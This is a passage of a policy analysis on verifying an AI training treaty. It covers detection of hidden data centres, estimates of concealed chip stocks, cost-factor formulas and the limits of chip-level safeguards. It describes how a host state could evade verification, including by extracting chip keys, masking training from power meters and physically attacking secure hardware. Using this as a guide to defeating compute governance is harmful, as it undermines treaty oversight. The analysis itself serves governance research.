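Koopmanschap and Barten's main test of satellite detection is a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They caution that this is a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

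The satellite method is known to work on sites that draw ten megawatts, but a thousand H100s drawing only about one megawatt could pass the limit in the MIRI draft in about 23 days. The method is therefore more useful against larger runs than against those just over the limit.

As chips become more efficient, a hidden site will be able to hold more computing power for the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. If it continued, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today would hold about 41,000 in three years. Plans for a real data centre point to a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, that site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts and should have 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. That would be 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt after two years.

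Electricity records might reveal data centres that satellites cannot see. Data centres draw a high and nearly constant load, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. Cryptocurrency mines have the same flat pattern, and American officials have identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Refrigerated warehouses and some factories have a similar pattern. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier for governments to share. But the data would come from utilities in the host state, which could alter them.

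A state could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. With such a reactor, the state would not have to draw power from the grid, but it would still have to release the heat somewhere.

All these detection limits are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. A state might build underground or inside an industrial plant that already uses a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart point out that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from any other large excavation. Baker and colleagues also mention hidden rooms inside declared data centres,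 where the extra heat and power would be much harder to notice.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. They found that an undersea cable could easily supply the 150 to 200 megawatts required, and that satellites would probably not notice the heat except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be more conspicuous. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need the same kind of pressure vessel, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Large training clusters also need constant hands-on repairs, which are very hard to do underwater. They concluded that a state would more likely build underground or disguise the data center as an industrial site.

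Satellite images are still valuable for checking what owners say about known sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two facilities, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, and found that the announcements and images did not always match. But analysts first have to know where a site is. Epoch AI searched for American data centres, most of which nobody was hiding, and it usually begins with news, rumours or existing databases. Even so, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI told readers it will miss some obscure sites, and that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

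### Informants and intelligence

Spies and other human sources can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could have them ready within a year. But small sites employ few people and leave little public trace, so human sources become scarcer at about the size where satellite detection becomes unreliable.

Agencies combine such reports with images and intercepted communications to estimate what a rival has. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that agencies develop ways of monitoring foreign AI computing without the other country's cooperation. Any figure for how accurate the results would be is largely guesswork. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a 2026 online analysis, makes the most specific claim, putting the median historical error in counting covert assets such as tanks and warheads at 15%.

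The origin of the 15% figure is unclear, and nobody can judge how well it applies to chips without knowing which weapons, countries and years it covers. Even if the figure is right, half of the counts were off by more than 15%. A count of 2 million chips would then have an even chance of being off by at least 300,000. According to the analysis, chips should be easier to count than missiles, which is plausible because so few factories make chips.

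The errors also tend to be underestimates. A researcher writing for Good Authority, a political science site, found that since the 1960s intelligence agencies had underestimated countries' weapons progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it. The exaggerated American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 were a major exception. If the same bias applied to chips, a state would usually have more chips than its rival's best estimate, and a verifier should allow for that when choosing f.

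### Three programmes that states concealed

The Soviet Union set a precedent by hiding the size of its biological weapons programme for 17 years after it signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that officially made vaccines and other medical products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not establish whether this was true. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

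Iraq's secret nuclear programme lasted about a decade and involved thousands of people. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began trying to enrich uranium covertly. International inspectors kept visiting its declared nuclear sites during this time and reported no violations. One of Iraq's enrichment methods used large electromagnets, a technique that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and that few analysts expected anyone to revive. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive searches. Information from defectors also helped them.

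A third deception was much shorter. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and Good Authority notes that the CIA gave no strategic warning. American spy planes photographed the launch sites that October, within months of the first shipments. The missiles were large and stood in the open, where American aircraft could fly over them.

A data centre is in some respects easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. It needs megawatts of power, and its chips come from a handful of companies, whereas fermenters and microbes are available almost anywhere. Iraq could resort to an old uranium enrichment method built largely from ordinary industrial parts, but a state without access to modern chips has no comparable way to train a large model quickly.

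Other differences favour a state that cheats. Enriching uranium leaves traces that inspectors can detect years later by wiping a surface, and the Sverdlovsk leak killed people. A training run leaves computer files, which its operators can copy elsewhere and delete. A training run also takes weeks or months, whereas the weapons programmes took years, so a defector who came forward after 17 years would be far too late to stop it.

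The historical record is also an incomplete guide because it leaves out any programme that stayed secret. Governments may have caught others so early that they never became well known, and there is no way to tell which group is larger.

### The published estimates

*AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. Its supplement on covert projects, as quoted in online discussion of the plan, estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by diverting chips for a year before the agreement began.

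That interval assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently and that China runs its diversion competently. It covers what China could take without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence", so American officials might already have strong suspicions. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before adjusting for the chance that the project is found later. In one branch of the scenario, about 500,000 H100-equivalents are hidden, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

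*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses a hidden share of 5% of one developer's computing power, or of China's. The Plan A figures are shares of the world's, so the 5% is less pessimistic than it looks beside them. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and China has about 2 million, as Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies, then 5% of China's total is 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the world's, which is well inside the Plan A interval.

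The table puts the estimates on the same scale. The last two columns are illustrative arithmetic based on those two totals.

| Estimate | As published | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, 80% interval | 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's | 20,000 to 280,000 | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Plan A, scenario branch | 500,000 out of 200 million | 50,000 | 0.25% |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | 5% of China's | 100,000 | 0.5% |
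| Koopmanschap and Barten, upper limit | About 1 million chips | 1 million | 5% |
| Epoch AI, smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.5% to 8% |

Hidden computing power should be measured as a share of the world total when the question is whether a secret project could overtake the rest of the world, and as a share of a government's own chips when the question is how much monitoring would slow that government down. By the second measure, the Plan A interval is 1% to 14% of China's total, which is much less reassuring. That share limits how much the treaty can slow a forbidden training run.

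None of these figures measures f. The Plan A interval is a judgement based on a model, the 5% is an assumption, and Koopmanschap and Barten's million is what public researchers would have left over. The smuggling estimate has the most evidence behind it, but it describes a system without inspections. On present evidence, a hidden share of about 5% of the host state's chips is a reasonable central assumption for a great power under a well-run treaty. The optimistic 0.1% of the world total is the bottom of an interval that already assumes good enforcement, so it would be a poor basis for a design that has to work against a determined state.

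"H100-equivalent" is also an imperfect unit for comparing different kinds of chips. The H20, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until April 2025, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, but ChinaTalk notes that its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at inference. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, so a hidden stock of H20s could be more useful for reinforcement learning than its size in H100-equivalents suggests.

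### How long a hidden stock would last

Chips break down, and a state that cannot replace them will gradually lose its secret capacity. There is little public evidence of how fast this would happen. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which used 16,384 H100s and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. If each interruption had destroyed one chip, the annual loss would be about 17%. The true rate should be well below that, because faulty cables and other problems can stop a run without ruining a chip.

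Microsoft's underwater data centre experiment gives a lower failure rate for ordinary servers without AI chips. Fewer than 1% of the servers underwater failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, which implies that up to 4% a year fail on land. A state that started with 100,000 chips would have about 39,000 left after five years at the 17% annual rate and 82,000 at the 4% rate. Failures alone would therefore not remove the threat within a few years. The state could also keep spare chips switched off until it needed them.

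Replacements matter more because they can sustain a hidden stock indefinitely. If a state secretly acquires the same number of chips each year and loses a constant fraction of its stock, the stock levels off at the number acquired divided by that fraction. With 10,000 new chips a year, it would level off at about 59,000 if 17% failed annually and at 250,000 if 4% did. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if the verifier tracks all new chips, it has to search only for those already hidden when the treaty began.

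A fixed hidden stock would also shrink as a share of the world total. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world total grew at the same rate, a hidden 5% would fall to 2% after one year and to 0.3% after three. This would help the rest of the world stay ahead of a secret project but would not make the project any smaller. If a treaty stopped chip production, the hidden share would stop shrinking.

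Better training methods could more than make up for chip failures. At the 17% annual failure rate, about 57,000 of 100,000 hidden chips would still work after three years. If training methods kept improving threefold each year, those remaining chips could then achieve what would take about 1.5 million chips today.

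## How much more expensive should cheating become?

Designers of a training ban usually try to make cheating many times more expensive because they doubt that anyone could make it impossible for a government that owns the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an online working draft, assumes that the host state and the verifier both have the most advanced hacking abilities in the world. Perfect security would prevent such a host from ever running a single secret computation. The draft adopts the weaker aim of making any evasion either very likely to be detected or "too small to be consequential". It does not specify how small that is, and it includes a request for readers' help with the question.

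The cost factor is how many times more money, time or chips a forbidden training run takes under the treaty than without it. A factor of 1 means the treaty has no effect, and an infinite factor would mean cheating was impossible. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) gives a rare measured example. Hiding training from a power meter took 93% more computation for the same result, a factor of about 1.9, and even then only about one run in seven was still undetected after a day.

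Monitoring also burdens honest users. According to the working draft, governments and companies would probably accept monitoring equipment that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. Governments would probably never agree to a design that stopped every violation by making lawful inference ten times as expensive.

### Money, time and the size of the run

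A factor of 10 could mean ten times as many chips, ten times as long on the same chips, or a training run a tenth of the size. These aren't interchangeable in practice, because a government can have plenty of money and still be short of chips or time.

Under a working treaty, a government that has hidden 10,000 chips and needs 100,000 may be unable to buy another 90,000 untracked chips at any price. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins AI processors to their memory, and that no other firm offers it at a comparable scale or quality. They think governments could halt production at any factory whose new chips they could not track. A secret factory for leading-edge chips would be too big and complex to build today, although they expect secret production to get easier if smaller training runs become dangerous and simpler chips are enough for them.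 Until then, a state's hidden stock is mostly what it set aside before the treaty began, plus whatever it can still smuggle.

A government that cannot add chips has to wait. At a factor of 100, a run that would have taken three months takes 25 years, and no government would bother. There is a limit to how long any run is worth continuing, because a team that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake one that started too early. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates the limit with a formula that Epoch AI researchers published in 2022:

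T = 1/g

Here T is the length in years of the longest useful training run, and g is the sum of the yearly growth rates of chips per dollar, training methods and spending, each expressed as a natural logarithm. A run of length T does work in proportion to T, but its chips, methods and budget are out of date by a factor of e^(gT) when it finishes. The product T × e^(−gT) is largest when T is 1/g.

Rahman estimates that computing per dollar currently grows by 37% a year, methods improve by 200% and spending grows by 250%, which limits the useful length of a training run to about four and a half months. He assumes that under the MIRI draft these rates would fall to 6%, 50% and 3%, raising the limit to 740 days, more than five times as long. A cheating government could therefore do about five times as much computation on the same hardware by letting the run continue, but informants and inspectors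 would also have about five times as long to find it.

Delay may still deter a government more than expense does. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a financial study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost. A government that believed it was racing a rival would presumably pay far more than a commercial developer to save a year.

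The largest achievable run is the best guide to danger, because it shows what kind of model a cheating state could build. China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, by the earlier estimate. If all of them trained one model at half speed for a year, they would perform about 3 × 10^28 operations. A factor of 20 would reduce that to 1.6 × 10^27. A factor of 500 would reduce it to 6 × 10^25, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which Rahman gives as 6.6 × 10^25. A factor of 1,000 would reduce it to 3 × 10^25, somewhat more than the 2.1 × 10^25 estimated for GPT-4. These figures are illustrative and assume that the government gives up every other use of its chips.

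All of these runs are well above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. Keeping 2 million chips from reaching that limit within a year would take a cost factor of about 31,000, and none of the designs discussed here is likely to come close. Against a great power, a realistic cost factor can keep secret training well behind what the country could do openly, though not under the limit.

### What a great power could pay

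Suppose a forbidden run would cost $1 billion without a treaty. Making cheating 10 times more expensive would raise the cost to $10 billion, 100 times to $100 billion, and 1,000 times to $1 trillion. An adversary who can spend tens of billions could afford only the $10 billion run.

A leading model in 2026 could plausibly cost a billion dollars to train. *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, an online summary of research, estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year and projects billion-dollar runs by 2027. Three years of growth at that rate would raise GPT-4's reported 2023 cost of $78 million to about $1.1 billion, and Rahman's faster rate of 3.5 would raise it to $3.3 billion. Both results are extrapolations, and companies seldom publish what they spend.

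The multiplied prices can be compared with spending on data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion in 2026, or 2% of US GDP, and that the worldwide total will be almost $1 trillion. They value a 100-megawatt data centre at about $10 billion over its lifetime. At 10 times its original price, the forbidden run would cost about as much as one fairly large data centre, which either great power could pay for out of a secret budget. At 100 times, it would cost 15% of what the American companies are spending this year. At 1,000 times, it would cost roughly as much as the whole world spends on data centres in a year, or 3% of US GDP. A country might spend that much in a war, but it could hardly do so in secret.

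The budget test is much less reassuring for small runs. A run of 10^24 operations needs about 64 H100s for a year, and those chips cost $2 million at the price used earlier. A thousandfold increase would bring the cost to $2 billion, which would not stop a great power from breaking the MIRI limit if money were the only obstacle. The test is therefore useful only for runs that are already expensive, and a state attempting one of those will probably run out of untracked chips before it runs out of money.

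### Where the thousandfold target comes from

The most specific target comes from a 2026 assessment of the verification measures in Plan A, the proposal for an American and Chinese slowdown described earlier. The assessment assumes that only 0.1% of the world's computing power stays hidden, the optimistic end of Plan A's range, and proposes that monitoring should slow training on all other chips by a factor of about 1,000. Slowing them further would achieve little, because most of the forbidden training would then happen on the hidden chips. The assessment adds that the loss to lawful inference should be much smaller than the gain in security, and that the host state should have to reveal few secrets.

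This reasoning identifies the point at which better monitoring stops being worthwhile. Whether a thousandfold slowdown would make the world safe is a separate question, and it is explicitly outside the assessment's scope because the answer depends heavily on how fast training methods improve.

Its target also applies to the monitored chips alone, so it is a value for the slowdown factor, s. The cost factor for the whole country is lower, because the cheat can use the hidden chips as well. To combine the two, take a government whose chips have a total capacity of 1, of which a share f is hidden. The hidden chips train at full speed and contribute f. The monitored chips make up the remaining 1 − f but train s times more slowly, so they contribute (1 − f)/s. Without the treaty the government could have used the full capacity of 1, which gives

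cost factor = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

With 2 million chips, a hidden share of 5% and a slowdown of 1,000, the government has 100,000 hidden chips, and its 1.9 million monitored chips do the work of 1,900 more. The total is equivalent to 101,900 chips, about a twentieth of the original stock. The table gives the cost factor for other cases.

| Slowdown of monitored chips (s) | 0.1% hidden | 1.5% hidden | 5% hidden |
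|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 100 | 91 | 40 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 63 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 66 | 20 |
| Monitored chips cannot train at all | 1,000 | 67 | 20 |

The cost factor can never exceed 1/f, however good the monitoring is. When s equals 1/f, the factor is already about half of that limit, so better monitoring can at most double it. With 0.1% hidden, this point is reached at a slowdown of 1,000, which is where the target comes from. With 5% hidden, it is reached at a slowdown of 20, and raising the slowdown from 100 to 1,000 would take a great deal of engineering but increase the cost factor only from 17 to 20.

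In the formula, f is the hidden share of the host state's own chips, and by that measure Plan A's range for China is about 1% to 14%. At the optimistic end, the cost factor cannot exceed 100, and slowing monitored chips a thousandfold raises it to 91. At the pessimistic end, it cannot exceed about 7. A treaty with China could therefore make little use of a slowdown as large as a thousandfold unless the verifier can get the hidden share well below even the optimistic estimate.

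Current methods are far from either number. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) find in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings could leave 5.9% of a declared site's capacity unaccounted for even under the most favourable conditions.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the work done by the two groups of chips adds up. A cheat may get more out of the chips by giving each group the part of the work it does best. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that with 5% of chips hidden, dividing the work this way could keep reinforcement learning close to its normal efficiency unless the verifier adds much stricter checks. The gain depends on how much of the work can pass as permitted inference. If half of it could, at full speed, the hidden 5% would only have to do the other half, and the cost factor would fall from 20 to about 10.

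The formula can also understate the factor, because it treats the hidden chips as if they were all in one place. A state that had to scatter them over many small sites would lose efficiency. Rahman estimates that training over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as training at a single site. If each hidden chip did only a third of its usual work, the factor at a 5% hidden share would rise from 20 to about 57. His model extrapolates a long way from experiments with small models and at most 16 sites, so the true penalty could differ considerably. A state that hid 100,000 chips at one site would avoid the penalty entirely.

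The choice of baseline probably matters more than either of these. The formula compares a cheating government with one that puts every chip in the country into a single training run. No government would normally do that, because it also needs chips to serve customers, run experiments and train other models. If the largest run without a treaty would have used 10% of the country's chips, a hidden 5% could do the same run in about twice the time. The cost factor would then be 2, instead of the 20 that the formula gives. Anyone quoting a cost factor should state the baseline, because assuming that every chip would go into one run can overstate the treaty's effect tenfold.

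### How better methods wear the factor down

The cost factor also shrinks with time, as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year. (This g is a yearly multiple for methods alone, unlike the growth rate in Rahman's formula.) After t years a given model needs 1/g^t of the original computation. The treaty's effect on that model has disappeared once g^t equals the cost factor, so

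years bought = ln(cost factor) / ln(g)

At that point the government can secretly train the model it could have trained openly on the day the treaty began. The table shows how long this takes.

| Cost factor | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 20 | 7.4 years | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 0.7 years |
| 100 | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
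| 500 | 15.3 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The duration of protection grows with the logarithm of the cost factor, so raising the factor from 10 to 1,000 makes cheating a hundred times harder but makes the protection last only three times as long. The rate of progress has a stronger effect. The calculation assumes that the number of hidden chips stays constant. If 17% of them failed each year, the high failure rate considered earlier, the protection from a factor of 1,000 would last 7.6 years instead of 6.3 with threefold annual progress.

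The budget test gets easier to pass at the same rate. After three years of threefold annual progress, a model that once cost $1 billion to train would cost $37 million. Making cheating 1,000 times more expensive would then raise the price to $37 billion, instead of the original $1 trillion, which was roughly the whole world's data-centre spending. The adversary could afford $37 billion, if it could get the chips.

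The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that covered 2012 to 2023 and looked at pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a similar 3.5-fold rate by comparing models of different sizes within two families. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of roughly twofold to sixfold, so sixfold is the top of a fairly conventional range.

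The sixtyfold rate is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It looks at models from 2023 to 2025, counts improvements made after pre-training, and fits a trend to the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. It estimates progress of 16 to 60 times a year. Some of this apparent progress may not be real, since newer models may be better tuned to well-known tests or may do more of their work at inference. But the estimate measures how quickly a follower can match what a leader has already done, and a secret programme would often be a follower.

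A more direct method gives an even wider range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) picked out individual models that matched earlier ones with less computation, and found that the computation needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some statistical assumptions can shift an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

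Threefold progress seems a reasonable central case for planning because separate methods give estimates near it, but a treaty that would fail at sixfold progress has too little margin. If the estimate of sixtyfold progress is right, no cost factor in the table would last two years.

### Would a treaty slow the research?

All these rates describe a world without a ban. Rahman assumes 50% a year under a ban, based on correspondence with Scher and colleagues, whose draft would restrict research as well as training. If that rate were right, even a factor of 20 would last more than seven years.

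Some evidence suggests that a cap on training runs would by itself slow research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many improvements help large models much more than small ones. It compares an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain over a decade with a gain that could be as low as 20-fold for runs of about 10^16 operations. Those are annual gains of 2.7 times and 1.35 times. Most of the gain it measured at large scale came from replacing an older design called the LSTM with the transformer, which underlies current language models. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that, historically, the most important advances took a lot of computation to develop and test.

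If so, researchers who could not do large runs would miss some of the best ideas, or fail to recognise them. But a run at the MIRI limit is 100 million times larger than the small runs in that comparison. The experiments suggest that a cap would slow progress, but they don't show whether 10^24 is low enough. A cheat with hidden chips could also test ideas above the cap, while honest researchers could not.

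Other kinds of progress don't require a large training run. Epoch AI suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Under a training ban, companies could keep collecting and cleaning data, using existing models to help. A cheater would also benefit from anything honest researchers published. Plan A tries to limit this by having the two countries rely on more computing power for their permitted progress and hold back new methods.

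AI could also do the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a world in which the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed while AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI. In 49% of the simulations, progress keeps accelerating on its own. Under a treaty, that would mean g rose every year, and the times in the table would be too long. But the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and for training new models, and a training ban would create both. The chance of such acceleration under a well-enforced ban is therefore probably lower than 49%, though Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty even in his setting.

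### If a smaller run becomes dangerous

A critic could object that making a giant run a thousand times more expensive helps little if a run a thousand times smaller turns out to be dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the same problem from the verifier's side, using the term "enforcement breaking point" for the amount of computing power below which a policy stops working. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A lower limit therefore gives inspectors far more buildings to check, and each one is harder to recognise.

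There is also no agreement on how large a training run must be to be dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap the size of a training run, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

Whether the critic is right depends on whether the cheating government could already carry out a dangerous run when the treaty starts. Suppose that danger begins at 10^29 operations, and that the government has 2 million chips, so its largest one-year run without a treaty would be 3 × 10^28. At threefold progress, it could reach the dangerous level in about a year without a treaty, but would need 3.8 years with a cost factor of 20. The difference is 2.7 years, the same as in the table, and it would be the same if danger began at 10^30. A cost factor causes its full delay at any danger level the government could not already have reached when the treaty started.

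Suppose that danger begins at 10^27. A factor of 20 leaves the government able to do a run of 1.6 × 10^27, so the treaty causes no delay. A factor of 500 limits it to 6 × 10^25 and delays danger by about two and a half years, less than half the delay shown in the table. The critic is right about this case. The same treaty would help much more if governments adopted it before the dangerous level came within reach, but nobody can be sure that they still have that chance.

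### Choosing the number

The erosion formula also gives the factor needed for a chosen period, which is g raised to the number of years. Five years of protection requires a factor of 243 if progress is threefold a year and about 7,800 if it is sixfold. If progress slowed to Rahman's 50% a year, a factor of 8 would be enough.

With 5% of chips hidden, the ceiling of 20 rules out the first two of these. A factor of 243 would require very strong monitoring of the declared chips and a hidden share below about 0.4% of the host state's chips, less than half the optimistic estimate for China. Halving the hidden share from 5% to 2.5% would raise the ceiling to 40, but this adds only about seven months if research progresses threefold a year. Slowing research from threefold to twofold a year would add about 19 months with the ceiling still at 20. Restricting research, the provision Scher and colleagues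 are least enthusiastic about, could therefore add more time than a large improvement in finding hidden chips.

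## What can chip-level safeguards do when the suspect owns the chips?

Both numbers in the cost formula, the hidden share and the slowdown of monitored chips, depend partly on the chips themselves. A state would find it harder to move declared chips into its hidden stock if every chip reliably reported its location. It would also find it harder to train on declared chips if every chip kept an accurate record of its work or stopped working unless it had permission. Engineers have proposed safeguards of both kinds, and simple versions of some are already on sale, but all of them have to work inside buildings that the host state controls.

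### Four safeguards and their assumptions

Most of these safeguards rely on a private key, a long number that the manufacturer gives each chip and that should never leave it. The chip uses this key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the private key. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk on existing products, explains that processors, AI chips and network chips can already use such keys for attestation, which means showing an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Some can also attest to what code is running in a protected part of the chip.

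*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a location check in which a server sends the chip a challenge, checks that the chip's own key signed the answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 5 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 500 kilometres of the server. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective for enforcing export controls, although it gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

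Usage logs record what a chip has done. In Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Inspectors would collect these copies from a random sample of chips and check them against the owner's account of its training runs. A simpler log would count operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner because they were designed for debugging and the firmware can access them.

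The last safeguard is the expiring licence described earlier. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building many small security blocks into each chip and having every block check the licence. Ansari reports that 10,000 such blocks would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. If the verifier issued the licences, this safeguard could still work after a government expelled the inspectors.

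| Safeguard | What must stay secret | What must stay unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | The chip's private key | The circuits that store and use the key |
| Location report | The chip's private key | The same circuits |
| Usage log | The key that signs the log | The firmware or counters that write the log |
| Expiring licence | The licence issuer's private key, which is kept elsewhere | The circuits that check the licence and stop the chip |

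If a state copied a chip's key, another device at the declared site could answer the location challenges while the chip was used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore call protecting the key the main security issue for location reports. A licence check needs only the issuer's public key, so the chip holds no secret worth stealing. However, a state that disabled the check would no longer need licences.

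### What physical possession changes

The makers of commercial secure hardware assume that nobody will attack it physically. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one widely used product, says that its security model assumes the machine's host will not carry out such attacks. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that both Intel and AMD exclude active physical attacks from what they protect against. This is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a reputable company, but under a treaty the host is the party suspected of cheating.

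Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that attackers with physical access can defeat current commercial secure hardware, in some cases for under $1,000. *Proof of Cloud* suggests adding evidence that a machine is in a trusted provider's data centre, beyond the attacker's reach, but that would not help a verifier who suspects the provider.

A state also has as much time as it wants. Someone attacking a rented machine must usually avoid breaking it or attracting attention. A host state can take a few hundred chips to a military laboratory and destroy them one after another for years while developing an attack, without any outsider knowing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that an attacker could similarly study replicas of monitoring equipment until an attack worked reliably. The verifier may be able to fix a software flaw later, if the host state installs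 the update, but cannot change the circuits of chips already in service.

More secure chips are possible but years away. Baker and colleagues say tamper-proofing for AI chips still has to be developed, and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If the computation needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, it would by then be between 1/400 and 1/6,500 of today's. If the treaty stopped chip production, the new chips would never replace the old ones.

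### What it would cost to break the chips

The cost of defeating a safeguard depends heavily on whether the state has to repeat the work for every chip. If the designers made a mistake, or gave all the chips the same secret, a break that works on one chip may work on every chip of that model. If each chip has its own key that can only be extracted in a laboratory, breaking one chip leaves the others protected.

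Suppose, for illustration, that a state wants 100,000 chips free of restrictions. At $30,000 each, they would cost $3 billion.

| Type of break | Extra cost | Total cost | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million of research, then $10 a chip | $101 million | $3.1 billion | 1.03 |
| $30,000 of laboratory work on each chip | $3 billion | $6 billion | 2 |
| Nine chips in ten ruined in the process | $27 billion for replacements | $30 billion | 10 |

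More generally, suppose the state works on N chips with a price P each, spends R on research and c on each chip, and ends up with a share y of them still working. Then

cost factor = (P + c + R/N) / (y × P)

The research budget has little effect at this scale because the state spreads it over so many chips. Even $1 billion, the whole budget of an operation at RAND's top grade, would add only a third to the price of 100,000 chips. For 1,000 chips, $100 million of research would more than quadruple the cost, but the total would still be only $130 million.

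Ruined chips are a much bigger obstacle. To get 100,000 working chips, the state would have to start with a million, half of China's estimated total, and then explain the loss of 900,000. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that would destroy the chip inside if it detected tampering. But a state that practised in secret would presumably ruin fewer chips as it improved, so it might not keep needing ten chips for each working one.

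Defeating the safeguards one chip at a time is also slow. If each chip took a day on a laboratory bench, 100 benches would need 1,000 days to process 100,000 chips. A break that worked on every chip would avoid this delay, and the state could develop it before the treaty began or before it expelled the inspectors.

A designer should therefore give every chip its own key and avoid any secret that would expose all the chips if it leaked. Redundancy also helps, but 10,000 identical security blocks may all have the same flaw. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* includes several variants of the block that designers could add for robustness. Designers could instead put the safeguards in one separate processor inside a sealed enclosure. Ansari considers this easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure.

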